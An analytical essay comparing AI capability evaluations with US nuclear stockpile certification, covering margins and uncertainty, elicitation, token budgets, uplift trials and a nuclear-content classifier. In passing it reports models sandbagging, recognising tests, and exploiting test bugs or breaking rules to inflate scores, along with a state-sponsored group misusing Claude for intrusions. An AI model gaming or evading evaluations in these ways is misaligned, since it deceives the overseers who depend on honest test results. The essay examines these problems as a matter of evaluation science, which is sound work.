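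3. Does a model behave the same way when it can tell that it is being tested? Defenders need testers to be able to prevent a model from recognising a test, or to detect when it changes its behaviour. Secrecy may help them a little, since a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. For critics, a model that hides its abilities would be one more error the public could not discover, though Khlaaf and Myers West are wary of attributing intentions to models at all. Advocates of outside checks need reviewers to have enough access to find the problem. In the auditing proposal, that means at least level 2, where auditors look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) with the help of the model's inner workings.

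4. How independent are the testers? Defenders have to believe that professional standards will hold even when an agency wants to use the models it tests. Critics need to show that such interests could plausibly distort a verdict, and the NSA's several roles give them material. Advocates of outside checks must find reviewers who can afford to displease both the developer and the agency. Liu's research centres avoid the developers' money, but they work for the same department as the NSA.

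5. What can outsiders check when the results stay secret? Defenders need it to be enough that people can see who is responsible and whether the government acts on the findings. Critics need that to be too little, so that only published criteria and results would do. Advocates of outside checks need a reviewer's public statement to give people a real reason for belief even though they still cannot see the evidence.

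## Whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure

The president began to require annual assessments of the nuclear stockpile in 1995, several years before the laboratories had a common method for making them. Los Alamos and Livermore started to develop one, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), in 2001, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office. In 2002, an advisory committee to the National Nuclear Security Administration still found the laboratories' certification process ill defined and unevenly applied. QMU is a useful starting point for the comparison with AI because AI testers also have to estimate how far a system is from a critical point and how wrong that estimate could be.

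### How QMU works

A nuclear weapon works in stages, each of which must succeed before the next can. A firing system sends a voltage to the detonators, which set off conventional explosives. The explosives compress plutonium in the first nuclear stage, the primary. In most modern warheads, energy from the primary drives a second nuclear stage, the secondary. Engineers identify the critical points in this sequence, known as gates, and choose a quantity to measure at each one, such as the voltage at a detonator or the energy from the primary. Then they work out the lowest value that will set off the next stage.

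Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers expect a primary to release 10 units of energy and that the secondary needs at least 7. The margin, M, is 10 − 7 = 3. The uncertainty, U, is the largest total error the engineers think possible, counting errors in both the expected output and the minimum. If U is 1.5, the ratio M/U is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, and the secondary would get enough energy even if the engineers were wrong by that much. If ageing reduced the expected output to 8, the margin would shrink to 1 and the ratio to about 0.7, and the engineers could no longer be confident that the secondary would get enough energy.

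The minimum matters so much because performance drops sharply below it. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues reviewed the method for the NNSA as members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Their report, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005), compares a gate to the spark in a petrol engine. If the spark is too weak, the fuel does not ignite. Above the minimum, the fuel releases almost the same energy however strong the spark is. Engineers therefore want to know how far above the minimum the spark is.

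Congress later asked for another review, which became the National Academies' *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009) and includes an unclassified example. Tests of many detonators show that they need 100 volts, with a variation of up to 5 volts. Engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, with a variation of up to 10 volts. The margin is 50 volts. The National Academies committee adds the two variations to get an uncertainty of 15 volts, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3.

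Engineers can measure the uncertainty in how detonators perform by firing many of them. For the nuclear stages, they estimate it by running simulations many times with slightly different inputs and seeing how much the results change. They check the simulations against non-nuclear experiments and the archive of past nuclear tests. Some of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, such as physics missing from the simulations or a bug in the code, and research can reduce it. The rest comes from real variation in materials and manufacturing.

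### Combining the uncertainties

Adding the detonator's two errors assumes that both reach their limits at once and in the harmful direction. Independent errors seldom do, so statisticians usually combine them by squaring each error, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the detonator this gives √(10² + 5²), or about 11 volts, which raises the ratio from 3.3 to 4.5 with no change to the hardware. With a dozen equal and independent errors, simple addition would give an uncertainty about three and a half times as large as the square-root method. Eardley and colleagues describe both methods and call addition the more conservative.

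They also define the margin differently, subtracting the uncertainty before calculating the ratio, so the imaginary primary above would score 1 instead of 2. By this definition, a ratio of 2 gives more than 99.8% assurance of success if the errors follow a bell curve and U is one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If U is an absolute limit on the error, any positive margin is enough. If large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, even 2 may be too low. For the nuclear parts of a weapon, engineers don't have enough data to know how the errors are distributed, so they estimate this from simulation and expert judgement.

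The laboratories also had not settled how large a ratio they needed. In 2003, senior weapons managers at Los Alamos and Livermore wrote that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty, but GAO pointed out that they did not define the word. Livermore calculated a single ratio for a key failure mode in the W80 warhead, though its staff said their method of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to give a single ratio at each gate of the W76, partly because it worried that the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was. Sandia had its own version and complained that the other two had left it out. NNSA officials defended these differences by arguing that two laboratories reaching the same answer by different routes provide more confidence than one. That argument is fair as long as someone can explain the cases where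 the answers differ.

In 2004, scientific advisers to the NNSA reported that they had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for combining the margins at separate gates into a probability that the nuclear package would work. This is difficult partly because gates affect one another, so a primary that only just passes can change how the secondary performs. Laboratory officials told GAO that they did not attempt the calculation and instead made sure that each critical factor had more margin than uncertainty. A high ratio of margin to uncertainty at every gate is therefore a reason for confidence in a weapon, but it does not show how often the weapon would fail.

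Eardley and colleagues, in their review for JASON, judged QMU "highly promising" but "unfinished". Four years later, the National Academies committee still thought that identifying, measuring and combining the uncertainties was the hardest part. (Five of the JASON contributors also sat on that committee, so the two reviews are not fully independent.) *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, a chapter of the committee's 2009 report, describes how little of the official verdict then depended on the method. In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories applied it explicitly to only one measure for each warhead, the energy of the primary compared with what the secondary needs. They had not yet applied it to safety or security, and a Sandia representative described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized".

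QMU was already useful to Los Alamos, which made two design changes that it expected to give the W88's primary more margin and closed an investigation that had been open for nine years. The reviews are now 17 to 21 years old, and the laboratories have presumably extended QMU a good deal since. The government accepted the annual assessments throughout the years when QMU was incomplete. It relied largely on the judgement of experienced weapon designers, which laboratory officials expected always to be part of the process. An AI testing body with imperfect measurements might earn trust in the same way, but it would need people whose judgement was as well respected.

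### How an AI test produces a verdict

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Testers think of ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks as safer stand-ins for the harmful activities, and try to get the model to complete the tasks. If it succeeds, someone acts, for example by holding back the release. If it fails, the testers infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

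AISI's narrow suite of cyber tests consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it timed real experts for over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Staff can then work out a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds in a chosen share of attempts, such as 50% or 80%.

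Scoring is easy when a task has a hidden piece of text to find, but written answers need a judge. For laboratory instructions in biology, AISI uses a ten-point scale on which anything below 5 lacks at least one essential component, and it has tried out some of the instructions in a real laboratory. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, staff normally ran each task ten times and averaged the tasks' success rates. They calculated the error in the average by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. This accounts for chance in which tasks the testers chose, but not for the possibility that all of them are poor stand-ins for a real attack.

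Even with software tasks, testers may have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules instead of solving the problem. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark results shared by OpenAI, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Much like the nuclear assessments of 2007, this conclusion relied on judgement where the measurement was weak. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked broke rules in similar ways, and that staff review transcripts by hand to keep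 cheating from inflating published scores.

**Elicitation** can change the result even more. Testers can, for example, improve the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. After AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens as before (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). AISI doesn't always do this work and acknowledges that its results may be too low.

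A larger token budget can make a still greater difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, tested models on the same tasks with different budgets. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest ones first. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

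*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports performance gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get these gains without any particular technical skill by paying for more computing time, so a test with a small token budget can miss abilities that an ordinary criminal would find. Outsiders don't know what token budget the NSA's benchmark allows.

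Someone must also decide which score on the stand-in tasks corresponds to unacceptable danger in the world. More tasks and more repetitions make the score more precise but do not help set this threshold.

### What a reassuring result takes for granted

Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind a reassuring verdict on an existing model. The first is that the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could do harm. The second is that a model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the dangerous activity itself. The third is that the testers have brought out the model's full ability, which they might fail to do because they lack the right technique or because the model deliberately underperforms.

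These assumptions are easier to defend when the threat is a human criminal. Testers can ask specialists what a criminal would try, and they can test a version of the model without safeguards, which gives them more access than the criminal will have. But a model acting on its own might find a route that no person would think of, and that route might not require the skills being tested. Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to justify either the proxy tasks or the elicitation in that case.

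AISI's results support doubts about using one task as a proxy for another. Models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even though their average scores rose. Failure on one task may therefore be weak evidence about a different one. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. AISI's simulated company networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. An alert security team on a defended network might still catch a model that can take over one of these. AISI says its results don't show how well models would do against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

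A government that wants time to prepare has to predict what the next model will do. Testers can look for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This requires seven more assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart assessed in November 2024:

| Assumption about future models | Could testers justify it? |
|---|---|
| They have considered every way in which the next models could do harm | Not yet for human misuse, though perhaps later; not feasible for models acting on their own |
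| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Similar difficulties to those with existing models |
| A model must acquire the precursors before the dangerous ability | Not rigorously |
| Testers bring out the precursors fully | Similar difficulties to those with existing models |
| The dangerous ability needs enough extra computing power for tests to catch the precursors first | Not robustly |
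| Testers track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, especially if developers have to report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want developers to publish such a list with their reasons and let outside experts review it. They want development halted if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. Their analysis is useful even to readers who find that remedy too drastic. They object to presenting test results as evidence that a model is safe when nobody can justify the test's assumptions, but they do not object to running such tests.

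### How fast the scores are rising

AISI's measurements show how quickly a test can go out of date. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half on average, and one had completed some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts. In AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025.

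In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 at 80% reliability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI reported on that spring, were well above even the faster trend. AISI had not offered the trend as a forecast, but as a forecast it would have been too low within months.

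The measured speed also depends on the token budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so for models released over the previous year the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Suppose a government sets its threshold at tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and the best models manage 2 hours with the smaller budget. They would need three doublings to reach the threshold, which would take two years at AISI's November rate or about 14 months at its February rate. But with the larger budget, the same models manage about 14 hours, which is close to the threshold. An official who saw only the smaller-budget result might think the government had more than a year to prepare.

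In a nuclear weapon, the minimum at each gate depends on the physics of the design, and ageing parts usually change over years. But a fixed AI threshold will cover more models with each new generation. Before long it will probably also cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in July 2026 that the best of these were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. The government then has to raise the threshold or accept that it no longer singles out the most dangerous models. If the threshold is secret, the public can't tell whether the list of covered models grew or shrank because the technology changed or because officials moved the threshold.

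Tests also cannot measure a model's full ability once it can solve their hardest tasks. As of May 2026, only six tasks in AISI's narrow suite took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small token budget. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon and could say only that they had passed the top of its scale. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) observes that many comparisons with human performance stop being useful once models become very good.

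### QMU applied to an AI test

In another invented example, a test of hacking skill has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50% success, and a model solves 30% of them. Here the safe side is below the threshold, so the margin M is 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. If the tasks are independent and the model either passes or fails each one, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so U is about 9 points and M/U is about 2.2. By this measure the model looks slightly safer than the imaginary weapon, which had a ratio of 2.

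If better prompts, better tools or a larger token budget could add 25 points to the score, and the testers treat this as a second, independent error, U becomes √(9² + 25²), or about 27. The ratio falls to about 0.75, and the testers can no longer say with confidence that the model is below the threshold, even though its test results have not changed. Even an uncertainty of 10 points, about what AISI gained from two weeks' work on a scaffold, would reduce the ratio to 1.5.

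Testers can use this sort of calculation to decide where to spend their money. Using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the sampling error but raise the ratio only from 0.75 to 0.79. Reducing their uncertainty about elicitation from 25 points to 10 would double the ratio. Eardley and colleagues expected QMU to guide weapons managers' spending in much the same way.

The square-root method does not quite fit, however, because it treats an error as equally likely to raise or lower the result. That is reasonable for sampling error, but better elicitation nearly always raises a score. It would be more accurate to say that the model's true success rate on these tasks probably lies between 30% and 55%, before allowing for sampling error. The top of that range is above the threshold, so the range gives the same warning as a ratio of 0.75, and most readers would find it easier to understand.

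The 50% threshold is a bigger problem. Engineers can test detonators to find their minimum voltage and measure how much it varies. No comparable experiment has established that a model becomes dangerous at 50% on the imaginary test, and there is no reason to expect a model that scores 51% to be much more dangerous than one that scores 49%. If the dangerous level could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, which is itself a guess, that would add another 20 points of uncertainty and lower the ratio to 0.6.

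Weapon designers can also explain why a primary would fail to set off a secondary, and they have physics simulations that show which changes would make that failure more likely. AI testers can read a transcript and see where a model went wrong, but they usually can't tell from this how it would perform with better tools or how its successor will behave. The weapons laboratories at least know what kind of failure they are looking for, although they don't have a complete theory either. GAO noted that the United States lacks a full set of equations for the physics of an exploding weapon, and Livermore staff used expert judgement to decide which failures to put on their list.

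Without a theory of why models fail, testers cannot use the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) to calculate the probability that a model is safe. The ratio might still be worth calculating, because testers would have to write down how much they think better elicitation could raise a model's score. Reporting only the sampling error amounts to assuming that this figure is zero, which hardly any testers believe.

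Testers need much less theory when a model crosses the threshold. If it breaks into the practice network without cheating, it has shown that ability, and better elicitation would only strengthen the finding. The NSA could therefore have firmer evidence for deciding that a model has advanced cyber abilities than for deciding that it does not, but unfortunately the second decision would be more likely to reassure the public.

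### Whether the tests are getting better

Defenders of government testing can reply that the science is improving quickly. In 2025, AISI released a statistical tool that accounts for the layered structure of complex evaluations, and a method for checking the AI models that mark answers. In 2026, it added a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. AISI also reads more transcripts. It explained in October 2025 that a pass rate alone does not show whether engineers could get a model to solve more tasks, and that a software bug can make a capable model look weak.

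Testers are also beginning to agree on methods. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI testing institutes, issued guidance for outside evaluators on choosing tests, running them and conducting elicitation experiments. It builds on earlier guidance from NIST. The weapons laboratories were slower to agree. Three years after the laboratories began to develop QMU, the NNSA's scientific advisers were still urging them to settle on a common language for it.

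The most promising work concerns token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report ability as a curve of score against computing power instead of as a single number. AISI now tests models at several budgets. It is trying to define a minimum informative budget, below which a poor score may mean only that the tester stopped too soon. It is also trying to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones. This research addresses a large part of the uncertainty that remains after better statistics have reduced the sampling error, which was the smaller part of the uncertainty in the imaginary test.

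If a model's score stops rising as testers let it use more tokens, they have some basis for saying how much ability they could have missed, though they still have to check that the test's rules did not cause the score to level off. AISI found that every model's score on a set of health questions levelled off within its usual token limit. In the multi-step cyber attacks, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and cyber skill is the only ability the June order's secret benchmark covers.

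## What the test results can be checked against

A precise score on a cyber test has limited use until someone can compare it with what happens outside the test. The weapons laboratories can compare their simulations with the records they kept of real nuclear explosions. By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

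### What the explosions left behind

For an underground test, engineers lowered the device and a tall rack of instruments into a deep hole, then filled the hole to keep the blast underground. Mortensen, Scott and Colgate (2003), in *How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification*, call such a test a complex physics experiment. The signals lasted billionths of a second. In the early 1980s, the team could lose its data if a physicist's forecast of a signal's strength was wrong by a factor of two.

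Even a successful nuclear test seldom showed designers why the weapon had worked, because little information escapes from inside an exploding weapon, as the physicist George Miller points out in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025). Designers could infer the yield (the total energy released) and some other broad features. They needed simulations for the rest, and they knew that the simulations of the time gave wrong answers. They calibrated the code by adjusting its inputs until the output matched a test, then used it to explore similar designs. Two tests within the same family of designs often needed different adjustments.

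The laboratories now check much better codes against the same test records. Miller, who directed Livermore from 2006 to 2012, reports that one simulation can now match the tests of a whole category of warheads, often without much recalibration. No single approach yet reproduces the entire archive. In the 1960s, Livermore's first two-dimensional codes seemed to show energy disappearing in nuclear tests, which is physically impossible. Researchers solved that problem only after testing ended, using better theory, better codes and new experiments.

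The archive also has gaps that nobody can now fill. Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official, points out in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026) that most tests were meant to explore new ideas, not to collect data for checking simulations. In 1992 Congress allowed up to 15 more tests over three years, and the Defense Department hoped to use some of them to improve the simulation codes. The Clinton administration extended the moratorium before any took place.

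New evidence comes from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In a subcritical experiment, scientists study nuclear material under violent compression without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. At other facilities, scientists X-ray a collapsing pit, the core of the first nuclear stage. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat and compress small samples to conditions that occur inside a nuclear explosion.

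Staff also take weapons out of the stockpile and inspect their parts. If a conventional explosive has aged, they can set some of it off and measure the change. If a metal's internal structure has changed, they can compare old samples with new ones. They then use a simulation to estimate how the change would affect the whole weapon. They trust the simulation partly because it reproduces the results of nuclear tests from before 1992.

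### Whether the archive is losing its value

In 2019 John Hopkins and David Sharp argued in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that the archived nuclear tests were becoming a weaker basis for confidence in the stockpile. Nearly all of those tests used newly made devices. The stockpiled weapons have since aged, and engineers have replaced or modified some of their parts. Nobody has exploded one in its present condition, so there is no direct evidence of which old tests still represent it.

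Hopkins and Sharp argue that even small changes in a nuclear weapon can have large effects, especially because Cold War designers had to fit a high yield into a light, compact warhead and left little margin. They also doubt that better computer codes solve this problem. A code earns full confidence by repeatedly making correct predictions, and no one can check its predictions of yield without explosions. In their view, the standard of proof has slipped from direct evidence that a weapon works to the absence of evidence that it doesn't. AI testers also rely on an absence of evidence when they find no dangerous ability in a model.

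Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, went further in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, published in September 2025. He compared stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flying them first, and called certification a "quasi-political exercise". His best evidence comes from an earlier pause in US testing, from 1958 to 1961. At the National Institute for Public Policy's symposium in December 2025, he cited a 1987 Livermore report on what the resumed tests revealed about judgements made without testing. Four weapon designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve, and a large fraction of the W47 warheads on Polaris submarine missiles would have been duds.

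That episode is the closest the programme has come to checking whether confidence formed without testing was justified, and the results were poor. But the laboratories of 1958 had slow computers, a much smaller archive and designs that were still changing quickly. Today's laboratories mostly maintain designs that have exploded successfully at least once.

George Miller co-wrote the 1987 report with two others, and told Congress in 1992 that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. He has since changed his mind, and his November 2025 paper replies directly to Schneider. He helped create stewardship, so he has a reputation to protect, but his earlier opposition makes him more persuasive than someone who had always favoured the programme.

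Miller rejects the aircraft comparison because the United States never tested nuclear weapons the way manufacturers test aircraft. It set off too few to measure their reliability statistically. Even during the testing era, he writes, experts certified weapons by judgement, weighing simulations, non-nuclear experiments and margins along with the test data. He also rejects the claim that the laboratories cannot make predictions about weapons in their present state, saying they do so regularly.

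The two sides seem to mean different things by "prediction". In Miller's examples, staff can forecast how ageing will affect parts and materials, then measure the effect. Hopkins and Sharp mean predictions of an aged weapon's yield, which nobody has measured since 1992. Miller is right that the programme checks many predictions, but it cannot check those about yield, which matter most to a president.

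Miller is also closer to his critics than his tone suggests. He writes that stewardship is valid as long as any changes are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and the margins are large enough. The laboratories are beginning to work on warheads that differ in some details from any they have exploded, though Miller places them within the range of well-tested designs. The further a new design departs from the old ones, the less the past test data can support it. Miller considers overconfidence the laboratories' main risk and wants an outside panel to review all the data, including the classified part. The most recent such review he cites dates from 1999.

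Stewardship's credibility therefore depends heavily on explosions from more than 30 years ago, which is why officials treat the archive of test data as a national asset. The head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, told senators in 2025 that the United States had collected more of this data than anyone else, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* argues that Russia and China carried out fewer tests with poorer instruments, and would gain more than the United States if everyone resumed testing.

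#### American testing policy since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the planned tests as "noncritical explosions", which would not be nuclear blasts (Madhani, 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*). In December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what policy change, if any, would follow.

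The administration became more definite about nuclear testing in 2026. In February it accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, and Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to match such low-yield tests (*US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, Tandon 2026). In August Yeaw defended preparations for explosive testing, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem 2026). But on 9 October Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, still described a resumption of testing as a threat (*The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association 2026). The available evidence therefore suggests that stated policy has changed but that the United States has not resumed explosive testing so far.

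Officials have justified the change mainly by pointing to what they say Russia and China are doing. Vice President Vance said that the arsenal sometimes needs a test to make sure it works, but the laboratories have not asked for one. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, once thought the annual assessment would need more evidence, and he wanted the test ban treaty to allow very small explosions. He now trusts the assessment, and told the December symposium that he would oppose new tests until it found they were needed.

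### Running the real model without seeing the real outcome

AI testers do not have Hopkins and Sharp's main problem. A trained model is a large file of numbers that does not corrode, and its developer can make perfect copies. Testers can run the model itself thousands of times, test it again a year later with better tools, and repeat any result they doubt. This advantage over weapons designers is smaller when the developer supplies a version without the safeguards that customers will have.

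AI testers have nothing comparable to the measured yield of a bomb. They want to know what real users and attackers will achieve with a model, but they can't responsibly give it to terrorists to find out. The closest ethical substitute is an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with a model, usually give both groups internet access, and set a safe task that resembles part of a dangerous one.

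Early trials tested written answers. OpenAI published one in January 2024 with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. A small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, found a larger effect. Participants planned how they would acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model under stricter safeguards.

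A written plan is still far from a working experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the participants who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%).

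The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the gap. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

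With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect on the full sequence. If models had doubled the success rate, the researchers might have counted ten successes against five, and a gap of that size arises by chance fairly often. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no one dangerous help.

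Results differ for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without. On most of the tests that had expert scores, the assisted novices beat the experts.

Together, these trials come close to checking a prediction against an outcome. AISI had found that the best models far outscored human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Someone with only those scores would probably have expected novices to benefit more in the laboratory than they did. A high score on questions about laboratory work was therefore a poor guide to how much laboratory work people got done. Practical skill may be part of the reason, since a novice can follow correct advice badly or ask the wrong question.

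Participants in the laboratory trial finished in August 2025, but by the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. A trial of this kind takes months, so testers can use it to learn how far to trust their quicker tests, but not to decide whether a particular model should be released.

#### What happens after release

Real attacks provide some outcomes to check test results against. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to try to break into the computer networks of about 30 organisations. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. It also reported that Claude's output sometimes exaggerated its findings or included supposedly valid passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

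Anthropic's incident report is useful to a tester because it shows what attackers could do with a model and what held them back, but Anthropic did not compare the incident with a forecast made before release. That comparison would require the original assessment of the same model, details of the tools the attackers added, and some idea of how many other attackers had tried and failed. Developers can look for misuse on their own systems, though they will miss some of it, and they see almost nothing of how people use open-weight models.

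### Claude and the nuclear weapons agency

The NNSA, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, has also worked with Anthropic to test frontier AI. In 2024, its specialists began examining Claude to find out whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear information.

For the classifier that followed, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, according to Anthropic's own account from August 2025. The agency's specialists used their classified knowledge to decide what to look for, and the list was prepared so that Anthropic's engineers could use it without seeing weapon designs. Anthropic then generated artificial conversations from the indicators and used them to develop and test the classifier.

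Anthropic's headline figure was 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. Given just over 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The results show that it had learned to apply the NNSA's indicators to the kind of text Anthropic had generated, but they don't measure how well the indicators identify people who are actually trying to build a weapon, who may write quite differently.

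The figures also imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, perhaps 75, were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 75 harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 4%. If, for illustration, users held a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 harmful ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones, but at a 4% rate it would also flag 40,000 harmless ones. The true rate may be far lower, but a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts is too unlike ordinary use to show whether it is.

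Anthropic got some evidence from real use after it applied the classifier to part of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged harmful prompts from members of Anthropic's own red team who did not know it was running, which was a fair but small test. It also flagged some harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic needed a second stage of review to recognise them as harmless.

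All these numbers measure how well the classifier recognises a type of conversation, not whether Claude could give someone real help with a nuclear weapon. The NNSA investigated that second question in secret, and Anthropic did not publish the answer, so outsiders have no figure for the danger comparable to the classifier's published accuracy.

### Scoring a warning that someone acted on

If the NNSA found something dangerous in Claude and Anthropic fixed it, the lack of a disaster wouldn't show that the finding was right, because there would have been no disaster if it had been mistaken either. The developers' warning about encryption in 2026 is hard to check for the same reason. If the codes now in use stay safe, nobody will be able to say with confidence how much the warning mattered.

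The weapons laboratories have had this problem for decades. Scheber told the National Institute for Public Policy's symposium about a warhead, still in the stockpile, that failed a nuclear test before 1992, and no one has explained why. Engineers changed its design and the way crews service it, but the moratorium prevented them from testing the repair. In another warhead, they had doubts about a movable part that let the military choose between outputs, so they locked it in one position. That may have prevented a failure or taken away a useful option unnecessarily.

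A tester's reassuring verdicts are easier to check than its warnings, because nobody intervenes after them. Suppose a testing body assesses 20 models, clears 12 and warns about 8, which the developers then fix. Over the next year, attackers use one of the cleared models to do what the testers had said it could not do. The public then knows of one miss among the 12 clearances, though others may not have come to light. It cannot count the false alarms among the 8 warnings, because those models were fixed. If people judge the testers only by their misses, the testers will be tempted to warn about everything, since that would make their record look excellent.

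Testers can guard against this by making warnings specific enough to check before anyone acts on them. A warning like "This model is dangerous" is almost impossible to score. If testers instead claim that the model can take over a particular kind of network for less than a stated cost, a second team can try to repeat the result on the unrepaired model, then try again after the developer's repair. If the attack worked nine times in ten before the repair and never works afterwards, the testers were right about the ability and the repair stopped that attack. They would still have to guess how many criminals would have used it.

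An outside group could also check the testers by giving them models whose abilities are already known. It could train one model to have a particular skill, leave another without it, and ask the testers which is which. This would show within weeks whether the testers miss skills that are present or report ones that are absent, without waiting for an attack. The weapons laboratories cannot run an equivalent check, because they would have to explode a sound warhead and a faulty one to confirm the answers.

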